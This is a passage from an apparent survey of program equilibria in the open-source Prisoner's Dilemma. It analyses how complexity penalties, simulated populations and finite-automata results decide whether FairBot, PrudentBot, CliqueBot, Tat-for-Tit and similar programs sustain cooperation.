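Garrabrant's game has two other equilibria for small e, both with low payoffs. In one, everybody submits DefectBot and gets 1. In the other, a share e of designers submit FairBot and the rest submit DefectBot. At e = 0.1, the 10% who submit FairBot get 2 against one another and 1 against the DefectBots. That averages 1.1, and the complexity penalty of 0.1 reduces it to 1.

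This second equilibrium is a tipping point. If FairBots make up more than 10% of the population, they earn more than the DefectBots and spread, and below 10% they die out. Without a price on complexity, FairBots can invade a population of DefectBots from any starting share, so the price also protects defection. For FairBots to spread among defectors, several designers have to think of FairBot at about the same time, or the few FairBots have to meet one another more often than they would by chance.

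A reader of Garrabrant's post found another equilibrium for values of e between 1/4 and 1/3. It contains all four programs, with shares of 1 − 3e for DefectBot, ½ for FairBot, e for CooperateBot and 2e − ½ for PrudentBot. At e = 0.3 the shares are 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%, and each program earns 1.6. Garrabrant's mix gives 1.7 at the same e. The reader hadn't proved that no other modal agent does better against the four, but the argument by depth applies here too. A program of depth 1 that exploits CooperateBot and forgoes cooperation with FairBot earns at most 1.4 at e = 0.3.

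At e = 1/4 the PrudentBots disappear from this equilibrium, leaving the mix of cheats, FairBots and CooperateBots described above. At e = 1/3 the DefectBots disappear, and the equilibrium is the same as Garrabrant's. But a price of 1/4 per level is large. It would take 0.5 from the payoff of a designer who chose PrudentBot, half of what a designer gains from moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

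### The case for CliqueBot

When Barasz and colleagues announced PrudentBot, however, a LessWrong commenter objected that two PrudentBots aren't an equilibrium once complexity carries a penalty. The commenter argued that CliqueBots are stable and exploit any other program that cooperates with them. FairBots and PrudentBots "cooperate too much", the commenter said, so harmless-looking mutants build up until there are enough CooperateBots for DefectBots to survive by exploiting them.

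The claim about PrudentBot is correct. At e = 0.1, two PrudentBots get 1.8 each, and a designer who switches to FairBot gets 1.9. But this shows only that it is not an equilibrium for everybody to submit PrudentBot. PrudentBot still survives as 5% of Garrabrant's mix.

The claim about CliqueBot is also correct. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, so a price on depth doesn't apply to it, and we assign it a separate price q. Two CliqueBots get 2 − q each, and a designer who switches to any other program gets at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium for any q below 1.

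FairBot can't match this because it checks only whether its opponent cooperates. A designer who submits CooperateBot instead saves q and still passes the other FairBot's check. CliqueBot checks whether its opponent is the same program, so a designer who drops that check saves q but fails the other CliqueBot's check and loses at least a point.

In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow (2008) proved a general result of this kind for payoffs that shrink with running time. He multiplies each player's payoff by a number δ, slightly below 1, for every step their program takes, and suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹² for current technology. A program that never stops earns nothing. In his equilibrium, each program checks whether the opponent's code is the specified partner's. If it isn't, the program simulates the opponent and then makes whichever move hurts it most. At the suggested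 δ, a million-step check would reduce a payoff of 2 by about two millionths of a point, while submitting another program would reduce it to 1 or less. The equilibrium is exact and doesn't require a mix of faster and slower programs.

Fortnow requires each player to get more than they could secure against a hostile opponent, because a player who didn't would save time by moving at once. A penalty for complexity therefore eliminates the most lopsided deals that CliqueBot-like programs can enforce. For example, a player who always cooperates while the other cooperates 60% of the time averages 1.2. That player would accept a penalty of 0.1 for using the program but would switch to DefectBot if the penalty exceeded 0.2.

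CliqueBot is stable only if it is already common. A lone CliqueBot in Garrabrant's mix gets 3 from the CooperateBots and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 1.2 − q, while the others average 1.9. In a population of FairBots and CliqueBots with equal prices, whichever type is in the majority earns more. Neither can invade the other from a small share, so the calculation gives no reason to expect people to arrive at CliqueBot rather than FairBot.

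CliqueBots also have to be exact copies. Suppose a population of CliqueBots is divided equally among m versions that differ only in a comment or a space. Each version gets 2 from its own kind and 1 from the rest, or 1 + 1/m − q on average. FairBots with as many different texts all cooperate with one another. With both prices at 0.1:

| Number of versions | CliqueBot earns | FairBot earns |
|---|---|---|
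| 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1.9 |

With more than ten versions, the designers would do better to submit DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues compared an ecology of CliqueBots to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. In an evolving population, one clique would win, because the most common version earns the most and spreads. That can't happen when designers write their programs only once and independently.

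The commenter proposed a generalised CliqueBot whose test for partners is looser than identical text but still strict enough to guarantee that they behave identically. Like Nakayama's test for kin, it could ignore differences in comments and spaces but would miss some programs that behave identically, and it deliberately excludes FairBot and PrudentBot. When two different designs meant to cooperate meet, each designer gets 1 instead of 2. CliqueBot is therefore the better choice for designers who can agree on a text beforehand, but a bad choice for strangers.

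### Gaps in the guard

The commenter further objected that PrudentBots fail to punish most kinds of exploitable program. One example is JustBot, which cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. JustBot has the same depth as FairBot, so it has the same complexity penalty and payoff among modal agents and can drift into Garrabrant's mix. PrudentBot cooperates with it. A program that recognises FairBot's text can still exploit JustBot, however many PrudentBots there are.

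Text comparison can destabilize the mix even without JustBots. Suppose that all the FairBots have one text and all the PrudentBots another. A designer could write a program that cooperates with programs that have either text and defects against all others. FairBot and PrudentBot can both prove that the new program cooperates with them, and PrudentBot can also prove that it defects against DefectBot. The new program therefore gets the same average payoff as PrudentBot, 2.1 before the price of complexity is subtracted. If the price of text comparison is less than 0.2, the new program gets more than the 1.9 that the other programs get.

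This means that the equilibrium needs either a high price on text comparison or FairBots that come in many versions, the same variety that makes CliqueBot fail. At a price of 0.05, for instance, the list program stops being profitable when conditional cooperators whose text isn't on its list make up more than 15% of the population. None of this contradicts Garrabrant's result, which covers only modal agents.

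### What the price should measure

Depth is convenient for proofs, but it is a doubtful measure of the complexity that designers would try to limit. FairBot has depth 1 even though it contains an entire proof checker, and PrudentBot's second level of depth takes very little extra code.

If complexity is measured by code length, FairBot already incurs most of PrudentBot's penalty, because PrudentBot uses the same proof checker and adds only one more search and the text of DefectBot. If the penalties were 0.3 for FairBot and 0.32 for PrudentBot, for example, the mixed equilibrium would have 15% PrudentBots and only 2% CooperateBots. Penalizing length therefore produces more exploiters and fewer programs to exploit than penalizing depth does. It also favors CliqueBot, whose code is short.

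If a program's cost depends on the longest proof it can look for, PrudentBot's extra cost may be large, because nobody knows whether the certificates it needs about failed searches can be short. If FairBot costs 0.1, the cooperative mix breaks down once PrudentBot costs more than 0.55. The length of these certificates could therefore determine whether PrudentBot costs little enough to limit the number of CooperateBots.

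A designer might instead pay only for the proofs that the program actually finds, so the cost would depend on the opponent. As Critch notes, the proof that CooperateBot cooperates is very short, whereas two FairBots need a longer argument. One of Garrabrant's readers objected to a flat price for this reason, and suggested charging for the length of the proof or for the time spent finding and checking it. This would make FairBot cheaper to run against CooperateBot, but CooperateBot would keep its advantage, because in a population of FairBots nearly every match is with another FairBot and requires the longer proof.

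**Number of states.** *Program equilibria and complexity* (Vartiainen, 2007) treats programs as finite automata that read each other's code, and penalizes each machine for its number of states. Without this penalty, there is no equilibrium in Matching Pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, because for any finite list of opponents a player can write a machine that beats them all. If the penalty grows without limit as machines get larger, only finitely many machines are worth using, so an equilibrium always exists.

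The effect of a small price depends on the game. In a coordination game where both players get 1 if their choices differ and 0 otherwise, Vartiainen states that the best symmetric equilibrium payoff approaches 1 as the price goes to zero. In Matching Pennies, both players' payoffs approach −1, the payoff from losing every round. The game is zero-sum, so these losses come from the price of the complexity the players use to try to outguess each other. Garrabrant's equilibrium is much closer to the coordination game, since everyone's payoff approaches 2 as e goes to zero.

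Complexity can also lower a program's payoff without an explicit penalty. Filan pointed out to Oesterheld that the more complicated a program is, the harder it is for others to prove things about it. Suppose that 5% of the population consists of FairBots that run out of proof budget before they can prove that PrudentBot cooperates. PrudentBot gets 1 against them instead of 2, which lowers its average payoff by 0.05. This is half the penalty for its second level of depth at e = 0.1.

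A penalty on running time affects programs that simulate each other, since a match between two ε-grounded FairBots takes about 1/ε runs. Filan thought this wasteful compared with a proof, whose length doesn't depend on ε. Oesterheld suggested a compiler that recognises the pattern and works out the result without making all the calls.

Without such a compiler, designers have a reason to raise ε if running time is deducted from their payoffs. As long as everyone they meet cooperates, a higher ε saves time and has no downside. But each increase makes the population slightly more exploitable, because DefectBot's payoff is 1 + 2ε. At an ε of 50%, that payoff reaches 2, as much as the residents get before the deduction for running time. DefectBots can therefore enter well before ε reaches 1, at which point the program would be CooperateBot.

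## Simulated populations of programs

Garrabrant's mix of FairBots, CooperateBots and PrudentBots is an equilibrium because no designer gains by switching programs. But a population might never reach this mix, or might not return to it after a disturbance. Researchers test this by simulating populations in which the programs that earn more become more common.

Most of these simulations use replicator dynamics, in which a type's share grows when its average payoff is above the population's average and shrinks when it is below, at a rate proportional to the gap. The model doesn't introduce new types, so a type with no members never gains any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) shows that if the only types are "cooperate" and "defect", the cooperators dwindle from any starting point.

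### A cycle that does not settle

Garrabrant simulated a population of CooperateBots, DefectBots, FairBots and PrudentBots, with a small price e on each level of depth. At every step, each type grew by a small amount proportional to its size and its average payoff. For small e and almost all starting mixes of the four types, the population went round in a large cycle:

1. For most of the time, nearly everyone is a FairBot.
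2. CooperateBots, which pay no price, slowly climb from a tiny share.
3. Once CooperateBots are common enough, PrudentBots multiply by exploiting them.
4. The CooperateBots collapse, FairBots replace the PrudentBots, and the cycle starts again.

DefectBots stayed very rare throughout. The payoffs explain why. Let c, d, f and p be the shares of CooperateBots, DefectBots, FairBots and PrudentBots. Subtracting one program's average payoff from another's gives a simple condition for each comparison:

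| Which program gains on which | Condition | At e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot on FairBot | 2p + d < e | 2p + d below 10% |
| PrudentBot on FairBot | c > e | c above 10% |
| DefectBot on FairBot | 2c + d > 1 − e | 2c + d above 90% |
| DefectBot on PrudentBot | f + p < 2e | f + p below 20% |

In this cycle, DefectBots can outscore PrudentBots only while CooperateBots are near their peak, and then by at most 0.2 points per match. During the long stretches when nearly every program is a FairBot, DefectBots score about 0.8 points per match less than PrudentBots. DefectBots therefore fall further behind PrudentBots with each cycle.

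FairBots are in the majority for so long because CooperateBots recover slowly after PrudentBots have nearly eliminated them. Suppose that e is 0.1 and the population is half PrudentBots, 1% CooperateBots and the rest FairBots. By the time the PrudentBots have fallen to 5%, they have reduced the CooperateBots to about one in a million. The CooperateBots then score at most 0.1 points more per match than the FairBots, so they take more than four times as long to reach 10% as the PrudentBots took to fall to 5%.

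Garrabrant also started the population close to the mixed equilibrium and found that it spiralled outward very slowly. He saw this in simulation and did not prove it, but a proof is short. Without DefectBots, the differences in payoff give two equations:

> rate of change of ln(c/f) = e − 2p
>
> rate of change of ln(p/f) = c − e

These equations resemble those for a predator and its prey. PrudentBots increase when CooperateBots are plentiful, and CooperateBots decrease when PrudentBots are too numerous. Near the equilibrium, the linear approximation has complex eigenvalues with a positive real part, e²/4, so a small deviation grows as the population circles. It grows by about 19% per turn at e = 0.1 and by only 1.6% at e = 0.01, which fits the slow spiral that Garrabrant saw.

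A population made up almost entirely of DefectBots stays that way, but the range of starting mixes that ended in defection appeared to shrink as Garrabrant lowered e.

Cycles of this kind also occur without proof search. In *Competition among cooperators*, Danielson simulated populations whose members had different reciprocal preferences, playing a variety of games. He found unstable cycles, as well as hierarchies in which some cooperators exploited others.

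### Newcomers who never change their program

Garrabrant's other simulation starts with a few programs of each type. Newcomers then arrive one at a time, and each newcomer permanently adopts whichever program earns the most against the existing population. This is closer to the situation of designers who write their programs years apart and can't withdraw them.

Unless the population started with very few FairBots or PrudentBots, no newcomer ever chose DefectBot. Here is how the rule works out at e = 0.1 with ten programs of each type at the start:

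| Newcomers choose | Number added | Population afterwards | CooperateBots | FairBots | PrudentBots | DefectBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 40 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| PrudentBot | 60 | 100 | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| FairBot | 1,400 | 1,500 | 0.7% | 94% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| CooperateBot | 175 | 1,675 | 11% | 84.2% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| PrudentBot | 175 | 1,850 | 10% | 76.2% | 13.2% | 0.5% |
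| FairBot | 3,150 | 5,000 | 3.7% | 91.2% | 4.9% | 0.2% |

The last three steps then repeat in the same order, and the population more than doubles with each round. The swings become regular, and the share of FairBots moves between about 80% and 90%. The population never settles on Garrabrant's mix of 85% FairBots, 10% CooperateBots and 5% PrudentBots, but it stays much closer to that mix than under replicator dynamics.

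Under the conditions above, with e = 0.1, no DefectBot ever enters if FairBots and PrudentBots together start with at least 20% of the population. DefectBot can be the best choice only when their combined share is below 20%. Only newcomers who choose CooperateBot could reduce their share that far, and CooperateBot is the best choice only when at least 80% of the population are already FairBots. If DefectBot does become the best choice, each one that enters makes the next newcomer more certain to choose it too.

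This result assumes that every newcomer knows the makeup of the population and has thought of all four programs, including PrudentBot.

### Eight programs with no price on complexity

In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues published simulations with more programs and no price on complexity. Their payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1, so mutual defection gives 0 and an exploited cooperator loses a point. Their basic library contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, CUPOD, simulated tit-for-tat and a bounded FairBot, which they call DupocBot. It also contains three programs that simulate their opponents:

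- **DBot** simulates its opponent against DefectBot and makes the opposite move. This is PrudentBot's DefectBot test without the cooperation test. DefectBot passes it and so exploits DBot.
- **OBot** cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- **EBot** defects against any program that cooperates with DefectBot. It cooperates with the others if they cooperate with CooperateBot or, failing that, with a program that copies its opponent's move.

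The proof checker Lean verified the outcome of every pairing except FairBot's matches with DBot and EBot. Those two outcomes depend on whether a proof that a search fails can fit within a program's length limit, which is an open question. The main results assume it can't.

Using exact arithmetic, Duclaux and colleagues then listed all the equilibria among the eight programs. There are 21 extreme equilibria, which are the corner points from which one can construct all the others by mixing. They fall into three groups:

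| Group | Extreme equilibria | Matches with mutual cooperation | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | 100% | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | 61% | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | 0% | 0 |

In the partly cooperative equilibrium, each player submits CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. In the defecting group, players submit DefectBot alone or mix in OBot up to a third of the time.

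Only CooperateBot, FairBot and simulated tit-for-tat appear in the fully cooperative equilibria, and FairBot has a share of at least 1/9 in each of them. This bound follows from the payoffs. Let c be the share of CooperateBots and t the share of tit-for-tats.

1. DefectBot gets 3 from each CooperateBot and 0 from the others. It earns no more than 2 if 3c ≤ 2.
2. OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from tit-for-tat and 0 from FairBot. It earns no more than 2 if 2c + 3t ≤ 2.
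3. FairBot's share, 1 − c − t, is smallest when both limits bind. Then c is 2/3 and t is 2/9, which leaves 1/9 for FairBot.

OBot exploits tit-for-tat because tit-for-tat only checks how its opponent treats CooperateBot, and OBot cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot is therefore needed against both exploiters, DefectBot and OBot.

To see which equilibria a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues ran replicator dynamics from 1,000 randomly chosen starting mixes. All 1,000 populations reached full cooperation. The surviving programs were:

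| Survivors | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot, FairBot and tit-for-tat | 955 |
| FairBot and tit-for-tat | 30 |
| FairBot alone | 8 |
| CooperateBot and FairBot | 7 |

FairBot survived in every run, with a final share between 15% and 100%. The three survivors all cooperate with one another and earn 2, so the shares stop changing once the other programs are gone.

In a real population, the shares would still drift by chance, and this could let other programs in. DefectBots can enter if CooperateBots drift above two thirds, and OBots can enter if tit-for-tats drift above two thirds. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which drift is harmless because every mix of the equally successful types keeps outsiders out. A population consisting only of FairBots resists every program in the library.

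### Larger libraries and longer proofs

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the simulations with different libraries. All the populations still reached full cooperation when CUPOD was removed. Adding two "troll" programs lowered the share that did so to 97.5%. One troll cooperates with everybody except a program with FairBot's exact text, and the other with everybody except a program with CUPOD's.

DefectBot gets 3 from FairBot's troll, while FairBot gets 0. In 23 of the 1,000 runs, the population was still at full defection after a billion units of simulated time. FairBots can recover from this because they earn 2 when they meet each other and DefectBots earn 0, but FairBots rarely meet each other while they are scarce. If they started as one in a billion of the population, they would take about 500 million time units to become common.

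When Duclaux and colleagues also added CIMCIC and its mirror image, all the populations reached full cooperation again. CIMCIC makes the same moves as FairBot against all eight programs in the basic library, but its text is different, so FairBot's troll, which targets one text, doesn't recognise it. A second version of the same idea was enough to protect cooperation from the troll.

They also reran the basic library, this time assuming that proofs of failed searches fit within the length limit. Full cooperation then won in 95.9% of the runs, and the other 41 populations were still at full defection when the simulation stopped.

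This assumption matters most for EBot, which, like PrudentBot, exploits CooperateBot and cooperates with its own copy. If the proofs don't fit, FairBot can't verify that EBot will cooperate, so FairBot defects and exploits it. If they fit, the two cooperate, and EBot earns 2 + c − 3t against a mix of CooperateBots, FairBots and tit-for-tats, so it can enter when there are more than three CooperateBots for each tit-for-tat.

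Duclaux and colleagues write that the assumption leaves the fully cooperative equilibria unchanged, but the outcomes they list imply that it removes some. In a population of two thirds CooperateBot and one third FairBot, for example, EBot would earn about 2.67, so that mix is an equilibrium only if the proofs don't fit.

None of the simulated libraries contains PrudentBot, but Duclaux and colleagues worked out its moves separately, which is enough to calculate whether it could enter the final populations. If the proofs don't fit, PrudentBot defects against all three survivors and earns 3c, exactly as DefectBot does, so it can enter only if more than two thirds of the population are CooperateBots. If they fit, it earns 2 + c − 2t and can enter when there are more than two CooperateBots for each tit-for-tat.

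### What the price changes

CooperateBots survived in almost all runs by Duclaux and colleagues, but they did not take over. That model has no penalty for complexity, so CooperateBots earn the same as FairBots once the exploiters are gone, and they neither spread nor shrink. In Garrabrant's model, they earn slightly more than FairBots and start a cycle, spreading until PrudentBots put them at a disadvantage.

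A penalty for playing FairBot would also protect defection, as it does in Garrabrant's game. With a penalty e and the payoffs that Duclaux and colleagues use, FairBots die out among DefectBots if their share of the population is below e/2. The populations that were recovering slowly from defection would then never recover. Duclaux and colleagues' finding that nearly every population reaches cooperation therefore depends partly on the absence of this penalty.

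If every program in their eight-program library except CooperateBot and DefectBot carried a very small penalty, CooperateBots would spread through the final populations. If proofs of failed searches don't fit, DefectBot could enter once CooperateBots passed about two thirds of the population, and EBot only after they passed about three quarters. Adding PrudentBot wouldn't help, because it would earn the same as DefectBot before the penalty and less after it. In Garrabrant's model, by contrast, PrudentBots arrive well before DefectBots and stop the CooperateBots from spreading further.

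If the proofs fit, EBot and PrudentBot could enter the eight-program population earlier, as long as there were few tit-for-tats. The length of these proofs could therefore determine whether the first programs to invade a growing population of CooperateBots cooperate with FairBot or defect against everyone. Nobody has simulated the penalty together with bounded proofs.

### Code length, mutation and larger program spaces

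Both models use short lists of programs chosen by people. The troll programs show how much this choice can matter, since adding two programs introduced failures and adding two more removed them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applied replicator dynamics to programs written by language models, but it compared only three broad types and measured complexity without penalizing programs for it. None of these simulations lets a population search a large space of programs.

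These simulations also do not penalize longer code. The equations for Garrabrant's cycle suggest that penalties of 0.3 for FairBot and 0.32 for PrudentBot would not stop the cycle, because the mixed equilibrium would still be unstable, with deviations from it growing by about 14% per turn.

Mutation could change the cycle more. In the earlier example with e = 0.1, CooperateBots fell to about one in a million, and PrudentBots fell even lower while CooperateBots recovered. A population of a few thousand programs would lose both types. If someone then submitted a CooperateBot before anyone submitted another PrudentBot, CooperateBots could spread unchecked until DefectBots became profitable.

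If a few new programs kept arriving, no type would disappear for long. In a population of FairBots, PrudentBot earns only 0.1 less than FairBot, while DefectBot earns 0.9 less. If both arrived equally often, selection would remove PrudentBots more slowly, leaving about nine of them for every DefectBot. These PrudentBots could exploit any CooperateBots that spread. But random changes to code might produce PrudentBot much less often than DefectBot, because PrudentBot is a much longer program.

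## Theorems and models from repeated games

Garrabrant simulated a short list of hand-picked programs, as did Duclaux and colleagues. Since the 1980s, economists have studied a related problem that needs no such list. Two players each choose a finite-state machine to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for them, and machines with more states carry a larger penalty. States are easy to count, so theorists can prove which machines survive when any finite machine may compete.

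### Machines and the price of a state

A machine is in one state at a time. The state determines its next move, and the opponent's move determines which state follows. The machine has access only to the opponent's moves, not to its design. The unconditional cooperator and the unconditional defector, the repeated-game versions of CooperateBot and DefectBot, have one state each. Tit-for-tat has two states, one that cooperates and one that defects, and it starts in the cooperating state.

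Abreu and Rubinstein (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, analysed players who want a high payoff from a machine with few states. Some theorists use the number of states only to break ties between machines with equal payoffs, while others subtract a fixed amount k from the payoff for each state. Some take the long-run average payoff, in which a few opening rounds count for nothing, while others assume that the match continues after each round with probability δ. If δ is 0.99, a match lasts 100 rounds on average, so the opening rounds matter a little.

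### The state that tit-for-tat never uses

With the payoffs that Duclaux and colleagues used (3, 2, 0 and −1), tit-for-tats playing each other cooperate in every round and average 2. If k, the deduction per state, is 0.01, tit-for-tat's two states reduce this to 1.98. An unconditional cooperator in this population also gets 2 from everyone but has only one state, so it earns 1.99 and spreads.

Unconditional defectors can't enter at first, because they exploit a tit-for-tat once and then get 0 from it for the rest of the match. But if unconditional cooperators are a share z of the population, a defector averages about 3z in the long run, which exceeds 2 once z passes two thirds. Garrabrant's FairBots have the same weakness, since they are penalized for a check that does nothing as long as everyone cooperates.

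Tit-for-tat's problem is that its defecting state is idle when it plays a copy of itself. Schlag (1993), in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, proved that if states have a price, any machine that is a best reply to its own copy must begin by defecting. The argument goes like this:

1. The machine must use all its states when it plays its copy, because a player could otherwise drop one and save its price. It can therefore punish a defection only by moving to a state that it also passes through in normal play.
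2. For each state, work out the most that an opponent can get from that point on. The state where this is lowest is the harshest punishment available.
3. Suppose the machine reaches this lowest point partway through normal play. The previous round must have been mutual cooperation, because an opponent's prospects improve after a round of mutual defection, the worst round in normal play.
4. In that previous round, an opponent could have defected, got 3 instead of 2, and faced nothing worse than what was coming anyway. Defecting would have paid, so the machine is not a best reply to its copy.
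5. The lowest point must therefore be the start. Prospects can only improve from there, so the first round is mutual defection.

A penalty on the number of states thus rules out every equilibrium in which identical machines cooperate from the first move. Machines that cooperate later must begin with a phase of defection, which they also use as punishment.

### Tat-for-Tit

Tat-for-Tit meets this requirement with two states:

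| State | Move | If the opponent cooperates | If the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (start) | Defect | Stay in D | Go to C |
| C | Cooperate | Stay in C | Go to D |

Binmore traces this machine to Rapoport and Chammah, who described it in 1965 and called it Simpleton, in *The Complexity of Cooperation*, his review of a book by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. The biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund called it Pavlov, because it keeps its move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Binmore classes it as a "mean machine", which starts by trying to exploit its opponent and cooperates only when it detects that the opponent is trying to exploit it too.

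With payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, its matches go as follows:

| Opponent | Tat-for-Tit's moves | Opponent's moves | Tat-for-Tit averages | Opponent averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy | D C C C … | D C C C … | 2 | 2 |
| Unconditional cooperator | D D D D … | C C C C … | 3 | −1 |
| Unconditional defector | D C D C … | D D D D … | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | D D C, repeated | C D D, repeated | 0.67 | 0.67 |

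Tat-for-Tit exploits unconditional cooperators, which prevents them from invading. An unconditional cooperator among Tat-for-Tits avoids the complexity penalty for one state but gets −1 where the residents get 2. It would do better than the residents only if the penalty were above 3 per state.

If the same machine started in state C, it would cooperate from the first round with unconditional cooperators and with its own copies. It would then never use state D with them, and unconditional cooperators could enter the population as they do among tit-for-tats.

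Unlike PrudentBot, Tat-for-Tit is exploitable. It returns to cooperation after each round of mutual defection, so an unconditional defector exploits it every other round. Defectors can't invade a population of Tat-for-Tits, because they would average 1.5 while the residents average 2. But Tat-for-Tits can't invade a population of defectors. If their share is s, they average 2s − 0.5(1 − s) and the defectors average 1.5s, so Tat-for-Tits do better only when they are more than half of the population. Tit-for-tat, which loses only one round to a defector, needs only a tiny share to spread among defectors.

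Whether a defector can invade Tat-for-Tit also depends on the payoffs. With the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a defector alternates between 3 and 1 against Tat-for-Tit. It averages 2, the same as the residents, and has one state fewer, so it can enter. *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) shows that with these payoffs and a penalty on states, no equilibrium machine can start cooperating after only one round of defection. A version of Tat-for-Tit that waits for two rounds of defection before it cooperates would need a third state, but would hold a defector to 1, 1 and 3 in turn, or 1.67 on average.

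### When complexity only breaks ties

In *Evolutionary stability in repeated games played by finite automata*, Binmore and Samuelson (1992) use a machine's number of states only to break ties between long-run average payoffs. For a resident machine to be stable, no newcomer may get more against the residents than they get against one another. If a newcomer gets the same, the residents must do at least as well against it as it does against its own copy. If these payoffs are also equal, the newcomer must not have fewer states.

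Binmore and Samuelson showed that a population of Tat-for-Tits passes. With payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, the most that any machine can average against Tat-for-Tit is 2, and only by ending up in permanent mutual cooperation. Tat-for-Tit then also averages 2 against the newcomer, and the newcomer can't average more than 2 against its own copy. The only machines with fewer than two states are the unconditional cooperator and defector, which average −1 and 1.5 against Tat-for-Tit.

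Unconditional defectors fail the same test. Tit-for-tat loses 1 point to them in the first round and nothing afterwards, so its long-run average against them is 0, the same as theirs. Against its own copy, tit-for-tat averages 2, while defectors average 0 against it. Tit-for-tat's extra state doesn't matter because the payoffs already decide the comparison.

Binmore and Samuelson generalized this, showing that only outcomes with the highest possible total payoff are stable, even in mixed populations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means everyone cooperates after an opening phase. If the residents' total payoff is below the maximum, a larger machine can enter because it does as well against them as they do and cooperates fully with its own copy.

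The socially desirable outcome therefore wins, but the machines that sustain it need not be nice. Binmore cites a related theorem by Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram that, once complexity counts, evolution destabilises every equilibrium mixture that doesn't contain a mean machine. Binmore also reports long simulations by Probst, without any binding limit on complexity, in which naive reciprocators such as tit-for-tat did well early on but mean machines eventually won. In a smaller study in 1987, Axelrod found mean machines thriving at the end of 11 of 40 runs. He expected them to die out once they had eliminated the machines they exploited, but mean machines that cooperate with their own copies can survive without others to exploit.

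### Look-alikes without teeth

Tat-for-Tit keeps out simpler machines, but Volij found that it is vulnerable to machines of the same size. One such machine defects once and then cooperates forever, whatever its opponent does. Like Tat-for-Tit, it has two states, and it makes the same moves as Tat-for-Tit against Tat-for-Tit and against its own copies, so nothing selects against it. Binmore and Samuelson called such machines toothless because they don't punish defection.

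An unconditional defector averages 3 against this look-alike and 1.5 against Tat-for-Tit, so it gets more than 2 once look-alikes exceed a third of the population. This is an indirect invasion, like the one that begins with CooperateBots drifting into a population of FairBots. Every machine with at least two states that is a best reply to its copy has a look-alike that cannot punish. The look-alike has the same states and the same normal play, but its transitions ignore the opponent's move. This is why Volij found that only the unconditional defector is evolutionarily stable. No larger family of equivalent machines is stable either.

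Both results use long-run averages and let complexity only break ties. They differ in the order of the comparisons:

| | Binmore and Samuelson | Volij |
|---|---|---|
| Compare first | Payoff against residents | Payoff against residents |
| If equal | Payoff against newcomers | Number of states |
| If still equal | Number of states | Payoff against newcomers |

Volij's defectors can keep tit-for-tat out because, in this order, tit-for-tat's extra state counts against it before its gains from cooperating with its copies count for it. Volij defends the order as the one that follows from expected utility, since saving a state in every match outweighs any gain in the few matches against newcomers when newcomers are rare enough. In Binmore and Samuelson's order, payoffs against newcomers matter more than saving a state even when newcomers are one in a million of the population, but they don't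 matter at all when the newcomers' share is exactly zero. Volij gives an example in which this jump makes a machine count as stable even though a player could do better by switching to a smaller one.

Volij also modelled a finite population whose members use machines with a limited number of states, sample one another's machines, and switch to a best reply. With probability one, everyone ends up using the machine that always defects.

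### Exploiters that keep the look-alikes rare

Schlag deducted a fixed amount from a program's payoff for each of its states and let matches end at random, with payoffs of 5, 3, 0 and −1. He used replicator dynamics to find which populations return to their original mix after any small disturbance. Among populations of a single type, only unconditional defectors do, because programs that behave the same way but don't punish defection undermine every other type.

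But the defectors' stability can be very weak. Grim trigger is a two-state machine that cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects forever. Schlag calculated that it takes over from the defectors if its share exceeds

> (1 − δ + k) / (4δ − 1)

With δ = 0.99 and k = 0.001, the required share is 0.37% of the population. This share approaches zero as matches get longer and the penalty per state falls.

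Schlag then considered populations that already contain a particular kind of exploiter. It defects in the first two rounds and keeps defecting until the opponent defects. It exploits a toothless look-alike forever. Against Tat-for-Tit, it exploits its opponent for one round, which triggers a round of mutual defection, and then the two cooperate for good. When players are patient, the exploiter earns less than the residents of a pure Tat-for-Tit population, so it stays rare. When δ is 0.99 and k is 0.001, it starts to earn more than the residents once toothless look-alikes exceed about 0.5% of the population. It then spreads and reduces the look-alikes' share.

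With this exploiter present, Tat-for-Tit and its look-alikes form a stable set. For very patient players, the population returns to this set as long as machines that punish defection are more than about seven eighths of it. This margin of about one eighth doesn't vanish as δ approaches 1 and the penalty per state approaches 0, whereas the defectors' margin does.

The exploiter has the same role as PrudentBot in Garrabrant's equilibrium, where PrudentBots limit the number of CooperateBots. This gives some support to Danielson's claim that exploiters protect cooperation. But Schlag's result holds only if the exploiter arrives before the look-alikes have spread, and if alternating between exploitation and mutual defection yields a lower average payoff than mutual cooperation. His payoffs meet the second condition, since alternating averages 2.5 and cooperation gives 3. Payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and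 0 do not, since both then average 2.

### Partial cooperation

Cooper (1996), in *Supergames played by finite automata with finite costs of complexity*, replaced Binmore and Samuelson's tie-breaking rule with a small payoff deduction for each state in a machine. With this change, their result that only full cooperation is stable no longer holds. A stable machine can approximate any average payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

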